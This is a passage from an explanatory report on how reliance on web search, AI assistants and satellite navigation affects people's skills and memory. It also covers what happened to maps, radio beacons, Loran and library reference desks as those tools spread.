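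Searching can also leave people overconfident about what they have just read. The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 paper, *Information without knowledge*, that compared people who searched for a particular web page with people who received the same text directly. The searchers pasted in the page's address to prove they had found it. Across five experiments, the searchers scored lower on a quiz about the text but were at least as confident that they had mastered it. People who reached the page through a link also did better than those who searched.

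Web search replaced other ways of looking for information, though, and the experiments had no group that used one of them. People who had just searched a library catalogue might also take in less of a book than people who were handed the pages. The evidence on confidence is also mixed. *ORCA.IT*, a study built around a test of students' online research, cites work in which people felt less sure when recalling information they had found by searching. Both results could be true, since a person might doubt a particular fact and still overrate their memory as a whole.

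If Ward is right, people will struggle to notice their own dependence. Someone who thinks answers found online came from memory has no reason to practise remembering or to keep a reference book, and will discover the mistake only when the connection fails. Similarly, drivers' ratings of their own sense of direction mostly failed to match their spatial memory in Dahmani and Bohbot's tests.

Reliance on search may also grow with use. Work by the psychologist Benjamin Storm and his laboratory suggests that using the internet to find one piece of information affects people's tendency to rely on it for others. Gong and Yang describe an experiment in which even brief training in web search strengthened the impulse to search when a new question came up. People can presumably reverse these changes in habit more easily than the loss of a skill.

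Thinking about a problem before searching for the answer seems to help. The Hechinger Report describes a 2021 experiment in which people who attempted a programming task before using Google did better than those who could search straight away. People with programming experience benefited most. A follow-up paper the next year confirmed that thinking first improves recall, but four out of five participants preferred to search first.

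### Finding and judging sources

Critics also suspect that people have become worse at finding sources and judging which to trust. The memory experiments don't test this, because participants didn't have to find anything. In *Information without knowledge*, the searchers found the right page but had trouble learning from it.

To show a decline, researchers would have to give comparable people the same test before and after search engines became common in the late 1990s. *ORCA.IT* measures how well students search, read and understand online, and reports differences by gender, type of school and reading ability. Because it covers only one point in time, it cannot show whether students have got better or worse, though it could serve as a baseline for later tests. It also cites a suggestion that people born after 1993, the so-called "Google generation", find answers faster than older people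 but have weaker working memory and less confidence in their answers. As with drivers of different generations, any such gap could have many causes besides web search.

Even with good records from the 1980s, the comparison would be difficult because the task has changed. A student writing a history essay in 1985 had to know how to use a card catalogue and an index, but librarians and publishers had already filtered out most of the rubbish. A student today types a few words and then has to choose among pages that perhaps nobody has checked. Either student would probably do badly at the other's task. Most people who grew up with search engines never learned to use a card catalogue, but that matters only where catalogues are still in use.

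The ability to judge sources is better suited to a fair test. Researchers could give people of any generation the same dozen documents, some reliable and some not, and ask which they would trust and why. Asking people to rate their own ability would be much easier, but Ward's evidence suggests that those who have just been searching the web are likely to overrate themselves.

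## AI assistants and the ability to work without them

People who use a search engine still have to read the pages it finds and work out what follows from them. An AI assistant can do both, so relying on one could weaken those skills as well as leave people remembering fewer facts. A natural way to test this is to let people use an assistant for a while, take it away, and compare them with people who never had it.

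A poor score in that test may mean that the assistant's users have lost the skill (deskilling), or that they never acquired it because the assistant did the work that would have taught them. They may also still have the skill but make less effort because they have got used to easy answers. Their effort might recover by the next morning, but people who never learned the skill would still have to learn it. Most of the good experiments concern learning, and a few concern effort. The evidence on losing an established skill comes almost entirely from one branch of medicine.

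### Learning less with help

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on learning, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The experiment randomised nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, who spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with a chatbot built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used a "tutor" version that gave hints without giving the answer, and the rest practised unaided. Everyone then took a test on the same topic without an assistant.

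KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with a plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than unaided students but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with a tutor version solved 127% more practice problems than unaided students and did about as well on the test. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, as the paper was first titled, suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch".

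The hints removed the harm, but students who used the tutor version did no better on the test than students who had worked alone. Anyone who saw only the practice sessions would have judged the tutor version a great success, so practice scores are a poor guide to learning when students use an assistant.

Adults learning on the job show a similar pattern. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a software library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution if asked. Then they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

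The programmers who used AI averaged 50% and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants and employs Tamkin. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, since the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own. Someone who can't spot a bug will also struggle to check code that an assistant has written.

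Participants with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average, against 25 for those without it, a difference well within chance. The study's design partly explains this result. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because the others got stuck on details of Python unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin then added hints on those details to the main study, and real work doesn't come with such hints. Participants also received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so they had no reason to stop and study. An employee who expected to use Trio for the next two years might have asked the assistant different questions.

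*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who worked with AI and 26 who worked without it. On one task, the students without AI took nearly twice as long (11.4 minutes against 5.9). They scored higher on a quiz straight afterwards and again after 48 hours. When asked to recall a line of their own code, 85% of them did so accurately at first and 65% two days later, compared with 48% and 45% of AI users. The gap in accurate recall shrank from 37 points to 20, but the share of AI users who couldn't recall any line rose from 24% to 41%. People understandably forget code they didn't write, and the extra time that unaided students spent on the material may explain much of the difference, but saving that time is the reason for using an assistant.

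Some studies find that people end up where they started. Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background did data science tasks better with AI, then lost the improvement when they worked without it. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants learned little, but people who would never have attempted the work without AI have lost little by relying on it.

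### Making less effort

People may also change how hard they try, and this can happen within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States, recruited online. The AI group worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant every problem and its solution, so its mistakes can't explain the results. They then removed it without warning, and both the AI group and the comparison group did three more problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

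| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without help (AI group / others) | Skipped (AI group / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the 10% against 7%.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the gap. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems or failed an attention check. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because weak participants could still answer correctly with an assistant. The second experiment screened people with a short test beforehand, and the gap in correct answers was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first.

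These results can't be deskilling, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The unaided group surely did better partly because it had just practised on a dozen similar problems, while many in the AI group had been copying answers. Giving up accounts for at most about half of the shortfall in each experiment, even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped. Some in that group may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. In the later experiments, the unaided group lost a sidebar too, but it held only solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips.

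The test came immediately afterwards, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. Cheating is also a concern in experiments like this. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, which also recruited people online, 35% and then about 25% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. For the main study, they switched recruitment platforms and could check for cheating with screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use other AI. If some did, the scores are a less reliable measure of unaided ability, and the error could run in either direction.

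In the most widely reported study of effort, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT used scalp electrodes to record the brain's electrical signals (EEG) while 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed the lowest neural engagement, according to Zhou's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Kosmyna and colleagues called the result an accumulation of "cognitive debt", a term that implies later harm.

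The main EEG recordings can't show a cognitive debt, because the researchers made them while people were using the assistant. Someone who writes less of an essay will think less about writing it, just as the hippocampus responded less when people in the Soho experiment followed satnav instructions. A fourth session, in which eighteen people returned and swapped conditions, came closer to a real test. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker patterns of brain activity when they wrote unaided, but they were doing so for the first time in the study, while the people they were compared with had already had three sessions of practice. Liu and colleagues count the study among those limited by small samples. EEG also doesn't measure how well people write.

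### Losing a skill one already had

Endoscopists, the doctors who examine the gut with a camera, are a good group to study for deskilling because many had years of practice before AI tools arrived. During a colonoscopy they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on their screen. This image-recognition software can't hold a conversation, so it is not an AI assistant in the sense used here, but the same question about deskilling applies. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

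Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

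Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be more a loss of effort than of skill.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Doctors may have been more rushed, and Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long they spent inspecting each patient.

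The results with the software are a further reason for doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than the same doctors had found without it a few months earlier, even though a meta-analysis that Budzyń and colleagues cite found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. A loss of skill could explain this if it was severe enough to cancel out that benefit, but so could a change in patients or workload that lowered detection both with and without the software.

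*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that shares an author with the Polish study. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then after it was taken away altogether. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. Among the experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

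Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss is temporary. When the Polish doctors' unaided performance dropped, they were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) does not fit this explanation well. In that study, one centre put the software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. However, doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

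The Polish and Norwegian results also conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. A 24% fall in the odds would take their detection rate from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large a drop as in the Polish study. So the evidence allows for a real loss, a temporary one or none.

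Skills may also erode more slowly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose early on while their expertise gradually eroded. Over a year, though, other changes in a hospital could also contribute to such a decline.

### What people who keep learning do differently

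Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users by how they worked. The programmers without AI averaged 67% on the quiz.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
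| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who delegated everything. Among the AI users, those who relied on the assistant to fix errors learned the least and took the longest. But the groups are tiny, and the 86% figure is based on two people.

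The programmers also chose how to use the assistant, and those who chose well may simply have been better programmers. The second fractions experiment shows how much this can matter. In the AI group, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, the 27% who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, and the 12% who reported not using the assistant got 89%. The unaided group got 77%. Those who reported not using the assistant had worked through the problems on their own, as the unaided group had, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, though three easy questions beforehand didn't reveal it. This could also explain part of the gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers. It also means that the similar scores of the hint group and the unaided group don't show that hints are harmless.

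Experiments in which researchers assign the kind of help avoid this problem, and their results are fairly encouraging. The tutor version in the Turkish trial is the clearest example. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentor for disadvantaged students that could not supply answers and asked them to think about strategy. It helped them manage their own learning.

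Assistants seem to do least harm when users still have to work out the answer, but it is hard to get people to accept that kind of help. Everyone with an assistant in the fractions experiments could have asked for hints, but most preferred answers, much as most people in the web search experiments preferred to search before thinking. A school can give students a tutor that withholds solutions, but they can get the solutions from an ordinary chatbot instead. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids" for this reason, and want developers to train assistants with users' long-term abilities in mind.

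### Comparison with satellite navigation

Satellite navigation takes over one task, and a driver who gets worse at finding the way can still do everything else. An AI assistant can take over many tasks, and one person might use it for arithmetic, reading, programming and essay writing in a single week. Some of these skills support others, so a student who never masters fractions, for example, will struggle with algebra. People also need some of these skills to check the assistant's work. Someone who can't follow a program may never find out that it is wrong, whereas a driver soon finds out that a road isn't there.

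AI assistants can also teach people things that navigation devices don't. Many software developers in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) said AI tools let them expand their skills more quickly, and some found that correcting the tools' suggestions itself took creative problem-solving.

Programmers seem better than drivers at noticing what they lose by relying on a tool. Participants in the same study worried about relying too much on AI and about gaps in their knowledge. Shen and Tamkin's AI group correctly rated their own learning lower than the other group did, whereas drivers' self-ratings were mostly inaccurate. Endoscopists may be more like drivers. Romańczyk, who works at one of the four Polish centres, said the fall in detection came as a surprise, according to Fortune (2025).

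The causal evidence is already stronger for assistants than for GPS. The Turkish trial and the three experiments on effort randomised about 2,200 people in total, while the main evidence that GPS use precedes a decline in drivers' spatial memory comes from 13 volunteers. But the experiments with assistants lasted between 15 minutes and four lessons, and they mostly tested people on what they had just been doing. As with GPS, such tests don't show a general loss of ability. Showing one in programmers would require testing whether two years of using assistants makes it harder for them to learn a new library alone.

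*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of everyday AI use cover many people but don't show whether anyone is acquiring a skill, while experiments can measure skill acquisition only on a small scale.

AI assistants have also changed since the experiments, which all used a chat window. People had to work out what to ask, and some of Shen and Tamkin's participants spent several minutes on a single question. They probably learned something from that effort. Newer coding agents can do a whole task from a brief instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people who use them will learn even less.

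## Maps, charts and radio beacons after satellite navigation

Drivers who can read maps and pilots who can fly by radio beacon still depend on someone to print the maps and keep the beacons running. Public bodies supplied many of the aids that satellite navigation displaced, and they announce closures in writing, usually with a reason. These reasons warrant some caution, because an agency short of money has an incentive to say that hardly anyone uses the service.

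### The end of Loran

The United States set up Loran-C, a radio navigation system for ships and aircraft, in 1957. Its transmitters stood hundreds of miles apart and sent precisely timed pulses, and a receiver measured the gap between their arrivals. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if two stations transmit together and one pulse arrives 100 microseconds before the other, the ship is 30 kilometres nearer to the station whose pulse arrived first. All such points lie on a curve. A second pair of stations gives a second curve, and the ship is where the two cross. The position was usually accurate to within a few hundred metres, which is fine in open water but much less accurate than GPS.

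The U.S. Coast Guard switched off most Loran-C stations on 8 February 2010 and the rest by 1 October. Its notice *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) attributes the closure to two decades of technical progress and the arrival of GPS. *Termination of the Loran-C Signal*, an alert to mariners, also cites the new administration's pledge to get rid of unnecessary programmes. The Coast Guard said that only a small percentage of the population still used Loran-C, and it urged those people to learn GPS as soon as possible. They had chosen to keep using Loran-C, and the closure left them little option but GPS.

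GPS was clearly the main reason the US government ended Loran-C, but the decision was controversial because many people wanted to keep Loran in case GPS failed. A team under Bradford Parkinson, one of the principal designers of GPS, had unanimously recommended finishing an improved version called eLoran and keeping it as the national backup for 20 years. The government had already spent $160 million over ten years on partly modernising the stations, according to Inside GNSS's *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*. The Department of Homeland Security certified that GPS didn't need Loran as a backup, although the government had not yet decided whether GPS needed any backup.

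The expected saving was $190 million over five years. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), an opinion piece from a foreign policy think tank, called this estimate dubious because the estimate left out the cost of shutting down, demolishing and cleaning up the sites.

### Thinning out the radio beacons

Aircraft use a separate set of ground beacons, called VORs. An aircraft's receiver uses a VOR's signal to find the aircraft's bearing from the beacon, and pilots fly from one beacon to the next. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs most American beacons, announced in 2011 that it would cut them back to a "minimum operational network".

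Age and cost were a large part of the reason for the closures. Flying, an aviation magazine, reported that over 95% of the beacons were past their economic life and that replacing them would cost $1 billion. Without GPS, the FAA would have had to pay for replacements or find another way for pilots to navigate. GPS therefore helped cause the closures, even though the FAA wasn't closing beacons simply because pilots had stopped using them.

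The FAA's *Provision of Navigation Services for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016) sets out the final policy. A pilot who loses GPS over the contiguous United States should be able to pick up a beacon at 5,000 feet or higher and reach an airport within 100 nautical miles where they can land without GPS. The FAA would also keep most beacons in the western mountains and any that the military needed. It counted on extending the official range of many remaining beacons from 40 nautical miles to 70 at 5,000 feet, which would roughly triple the area each one covers.

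Pilots' groups fought for a larger network. AOPA's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, takes credit for reducing the number of closures and for raising the number of designated backup airports from 145 to 189. The number of planned closures has since fallen again:

| Date | Planned closures | Closed by then |
|---|---|---|
| First proposals, 2011 | about 500 | none |
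| After consultation | 308 | not given |
| July 2025 | 302 | 200 |
| April 2026 | 219 | 215 |

The last decrease came from the end of the programme, not from lobbying. *FAA Navigation Programs Update* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that the programme would end in July 2026 because of funding constraints and other priorities. Programme-funded closures would stop on 9 July, and the FAA would keep extra beacons, though its regional centres may still close some.

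The shortage of money therefore spared some beacons, but it also left gaps in coverage. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal by an engineer on the programme, explains that test flights found weaker coverage than planned and that the programme ended before it could fill all the gaps. It proposes shading the gaps on charts because coverage is now too complicated for pilots to work out themselves. At an FAA charting group meeting in April, most speakers wanted the data but not the shading, according to the FAA's *Charting Group Minutes* (2026). One argued that most pilots aren't concerned about coverage at 5,000 feet. The group left the question open.

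The remaining beacons are also wearing out. At the same month's meeting of GPS users, Lawrence said most were over 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable". The FAA has no contract for buying replacements and can't afford to develop a new design. Its options include stripping some beacons for parts to keep others going. A market survey in 2025 found only two vendors with workable products.

Many airliners, by contrast, can fix their position from distance-measuring stations on the ground. The FAA is adding about 123 of these stations to fill gaps and had 17 in place by July 2025, according to its *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025). The work around busy airports runs to 2035. An agency can evidently build up a ground-based alternative when airlines need it to keep flying during a GPS failure. The beacons mainly serve private pilots, who have less at stake commercially.

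The FAA also asks those pilots to keep in practice by flying beacon approaches without loading them into the GPS unit, which would do the navigating for them. But it doesn't require them to carry any other navigation receiver if their GPS uses WAAS, a correction service that makes GPS accurate enough for guided landings. Such an aircraft can legally fly with no backup on board, even if the FAA keeps the beacons running.

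### Nautical charts

Electronic charts did as much as GPS to displace paper charts on ships. An electronic chart is most useful when GPS shows the ship moving across it. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which charts American waters, set out its plan to withdraw paper charts in 2019. Over half of the public comments supported keeping them, especially as a backup, according to the trade news site Marine Link. About 70% of the comments came from recreational boaters. NOAA still withdrew its last traditional paper chart on 5 December 2024, according to its *Best practices for creating and maintaining ENC-derived paper nautical charts* (2024).

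NOAA still offers a way to make paper charts, though. Its online tool, NOAA Custom Chart, lets anyone choose an area and scale and make a chart from the current electronic data. Skippers have to know that the tool exists and arrange the printing themselves. But NOAA still maintains the survey data, the costly part of a chart, for the electronic version. The loss is therefore much smaller than the loss of Loran, whose signal disappeared.

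In July 2022 the UK Hydrographic Office (UKHO), whose Admiralty charts ships use worldwide, announced a similar plan to stop producing paper charts by late 2026, because more users were relying mainly on digital products. Seven months later it postponed the withdrawal until at least 2030, after hearing from users who had no approved alternative.

Large ships can replace paper charts with a certified electronic system called ECDIS. Fishing boats, rescue craft, smaller passenger vessels and yachts mostly don't carry it, and no international standard covered the simpler systems that would suit them. UKHO (2023) acknowledged that these vessels represent a larger share of mariners than ECDIS users do, and promised to maintain a paper service during the transition. Demand for paper was declining overall, as UKHO also noted, but many mariners had no suitable replacement.

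UKHO has since found a cheaper way to keep producing paper charts. According to its *Important information about changes to chart presentation*, it now produces some new editions directly from its electronic data, with somewhat different symbols and colours. Both countries therefore now generate paper charts from a digital original. The main remaining difference is that the British agency still issues the chart, while in the United States the user orders or prints it.

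### Road maps and walking maps

American states used to give away huge numbers of road maps. Newsday's *Paper maps are shown the door in GPS era* quotes a former travel bookseller who dated the fall in map sales to about 2003, when GPS units became cheap enough to give as Christmas presents. State transport departments then printed fewer maps, sometimes to save money and sometimes because demand had fallen.

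Washington State stopped offering paper highway maps. It attributed the decision to budget cuts as well as GPS and online directions, in a notice reproduced in Iowa Highway Ends' *WA state DOT*. In Iowa, a shortage of funds reduced the print run from the usual 1.4 million maps to about 600,000, according to The Gazette, a local newspaper. The head of the transport department asked for another $79,000 to print about 1.2 million the next year. If that money was for the 600,000 additional maps, each would have cost about 13 cents.

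At that price, the maps were a small expense for a state. GPS probably mattered because it made them easy to cut without much complaint. Other states chose differently. Illinois, for example, recently issued a new paper map with updates for the 2026 centenary of Route 66, according to AASHTO Journal. So GPS didn't make withdrawal inevitable, even though drivers everywhere had access to the same phones and satellites.

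Sales of British walking maps fit the pattern even less well. Paper map sales at Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, fell over the decade to 2014. They then rose by 3% in 2014 and by 7% in the financial year 2014–15, according to Ordnance Survey's *The paper map revolution*. In 2017–18 the agency sold 1.73 million maps, 7% more than the year before, according to GeoConnexion's *Ordnance Survey announce rise in sales* (2018). Subscriptions to the agency's map app rose by 94% in the same year.

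Smartphones spread fast over that period, so they can't have been driving walkers away from paper at a steady rate. Bad weather, a flat battery or patchy signal can also make a phone unreliable on a hill. A walker who buys both formats is treating the paper map as a complement to the app.

The recovery hasn't lasted. Paper map revenue fell from £7.9 million to £7.4 million in 2024–25, according to City AM's *Ordnance Survey*, and Ordnance Survey's *Annual Report and Financial Statements 2025-2026* (2026) shows a further fall of 13%, to £6.5 million. Revenue from the app grew to £12.5 million. These figures measure revenue, so they don't show exactly how many fewer maps people bought.

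The same accounts show how fragile the supply of a familiar product can be. In August 2025 Ordnance Survey bought the 75% of its map printer, Dennis Maps, that it didn't already own. It paid £1 for a stake with about £1.1 million of net assets. The deal let the previous shareholder leave and gave the agency control of what it called a key strategic supplier. A supplier bought mainly for its assets wouldn't normally sell for £1, and an agency with no other reason to care about paper maps might have let the printer go.

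### Why GPS fails, and what a failure costs

*Jamming*, or drowning out a signal with a stronger one, takes little equipment in the case of GPS. The satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and each one's signal is equivalent to about 500 watts spread evenly in all directions. A one-watt transmitter 10 kilometres from an aircraft is about 2,000 times nearer than the satellite. Because signal strength falls with the square of distance, the transmitter's signal would arrive about 4 million times stronger if both had the same power. The satellite is 500 times more powerful, so the transmitter's signal arrives about 8,000 times stronger, provided nothing stands in the way.

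*Spoofing* means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals so that a receiver calculates a false position. It can be more dangerous than jamming, because a jammed receiver usually indicates that it has lost its signal, while a spoofed one may give no warning. The format of the civilian signal is public, and standard receivers cannot confirm that it came from a satellite. Lawrence lists work on authenticating civilian signals among the FAA's current tasks.

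Interference with satellite navigation has grown sharply around war zones. Six countries in the Baltic region told the UN's civil aviation agency that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights there in the first four months of 2025. Sweden's transport agency recorded 733 incidents by late August that year, compared with 55 in the whole of 2023. At sea, the tracking company Windward estimated that interference disrupted nearly a thousand ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. When war broke out there again at the end of February 2026, Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in a single day.

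Nearly all the flights counted in these figures landed safely, largely because airliners carry other instruments and airports still have ground-based landing aids. In August 2025, Bulgarian controllers offered those aids to an aircraft carrying Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, after a reported loss of GPS near Plovdiv. Newspapers said the pilots had used paper maps. The tracking service Flightradar24 disputed the whole account because the aircraft had reported good GPS signal quality throughout the flight. Shipping has suffered clearer harm. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea in May 2025, and analysts who studied its track blamed jamming.

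Natural disturbances can also disrupt satellite navigation. Lawrence reports that a storm in the upper atmosphere interrupted the precise landing service that WAAS provides across the contiguous United States and Alaska between 19 and 21 January 2026, although less precise guidance kept working.

Estimates of the cost of a complete outage are much larger than the cost of any incident so far. RTI International, a research institute, calculated for the US government in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the country about $1 billion a day. London Economics, a consultancy, estimated in 2023 that losing satellite navigation for a week would cost Britain £7.6 billion. Both figures are for a failure of the whole system, whereas jamming affects one region at a time. Much of the loss would come from disruption to phone networks and other infrastructure that take precise time from the satellites. Paper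 charts and VOR beacons cannot supply that time, but eLoran can provide it as well as position.

These figures allow a rough check of the decision to shut down Loran, which was supposed to save $38 million a year. If eLoran had halved the losses from an outage, it would have saved $500 million for each day of failure, so one such day every 13 years would have covered the annual expense. This leaves out the cost of finishing the upgrade and fitting receivers, and halving the losses is a generous assumption if few people own a receiver. No nationwide outage has happened since 2010, so the government has come out ahead so far, as is usual after giving up protection against a rare event.

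### Bringing alternatives back

Navigation by the stars, one of the oldest alternatives, was the easiest to restore. The US Navy stopped teaching it to most officers in the 2000s. It resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011 and returned the subject to the Naval Academy's curriculum in 2015, because officers were worried about attacks on GPS and computer systems. A navigator uses a sextant to measure a star's angle above the horizon at a known time, which places the ship somewhere on a large circle on the Earth's surface. A second star gives another circle that crosses the first at two points, and a third star shows which point is right. An error of one-sixtieth of a degree in the angle shifts the circle by one nautical mile.

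The Navy needed no new infrastructure to resume teaching celestial navigation, because almanacs and sextants were still available. It could also learn from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching the method. However, the Naval Academy's new course gave midshipmen only a few hours of it. That is enough to explain the principle but probably not to make anyone good at it on a moving deck.

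Ground transmitters are much harder to replace. South Korea had a strong reason to try, because North Korea had repeatedly jammed GPS, affecting hundreds of ships and aircraft. It still had working Loran-C stations at Pohang and Gwangju, so its engineers could upgrade those and add a new test transmitter instead of starting from scratch. The United States had given up that advantage quickly. The Coast Guard demolished the Loran mast at Port Clarence, Alaska, over 400 metres tall, less than three months after the signal ended.

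In 2014 Britain had an eLoran service for ships approaching several ports, accurate to about 10 metres. It depended on transmitters in other countries, because a receiver needs several stations to find a position. When France and Norway decided to close theirs at the end of 2015, the British service ended as well, though one transmitter, at Anthorn in Cumbria, kept broadcasting time. After several years of growing concern about interference with satellite navigation, the government committed about £70 million to eLoran in November 2025, as part of a £155 million package for backups. Britain will have to build transmitters to replace the foreign ones, and the new service will start more than a decade after the first one ended.

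The American government has taken longer to decide on a backup for GPS. In 2018 Congress told the Department of Transportation to set up a ground-based backup for GPS timing within two years, subject to funding, but never provided enough money to build it. The department tested technologies from 11 companies and recommended a mixture, but did not choose one for the whole country. In March 2025, fifteen years after the Loran shutdown, the Federal Communications Commission was still asking the public what could back up GPS.

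The lack of receivers is a further obstacle to eLoran, even if the transmitters are funded. Manufacturers have little reason to make receivers before there is a signal, and ministers have to justify a signal that almost nobody can use yet. The VOR network avoided this problem because the FAA shrank it without switching it off. Aircraft that already carried VOR receivers could use the extended ranges of the remaining beacons without new equipment.

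## Libraries, directories and the open web after search engines

Public agencies ran most of the navigation aids that GPS displaced, but the alternatives to web search had more varied backers. Universities funded reference desks, companies printed telephone directories and encyclopedias, and editors compiled lists of websites by hand. All of these declined after the mid-1990s, but web search arrived together with home computers, online databases and mobile phones, any of which could have contributed. Dates help to separate these causes, because a decline that began before search engines existed must have started for another reason.

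### Reference desks

The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) counts the questions people ask librarians at its members, mostly large university libraries in North America. The table shows the count for the median library in selected years. It combines two editions of the statistics, and ARL made slight revisions between them.

| Year | Reference questions | Loans | Items borrowed from other libraries | Group teaching sessions | Staff |
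|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 125,103 | 509,673 | 10,397 | 508 | 271 |
| 1996 | 155,336 | 560,244 | 15,278 | 719 | 264 |
| 2000 | 117,027 | 482,542 | 20,475 | 722 | 267 |
| 2005 | 66,300 | 473,216 | 25,729 | 803 | 267 |

Questions at university library reference desks rose by about a quarter between 1991 and 1996, then fell by 57% over the next nine years. By 1998, the year Google was founded, they had dropped 14% from the peak. Google therefore can't have started the decline, although AltaVista and other early search engines may have contributed. So may the article databases that libraries were putting online, which let students search from their rooms instead of at the desk with a librarian's help. The web in general is the safer explanation for the start of the decline. Google probably contributed more after 2000, but there is no comparison group of universities without it to test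 this.

Loans fell much less than questions to librarians, and borrowing from other libraries more than doubled. Readers still wanted books, but fewer needed help finding them. By 2005 the median library received less than half as many questions as before, but its staff numbers had hardly changed. Librarians were also teaching many more group sessions.

The count of questions probably overstates the decline, partly because it treats a question that takes an hour the same as a request for directions. ARL pointed out that the people who still came to the desk often needed more help than before, and that librarians were also answering questions online and in consultations elsewhere.

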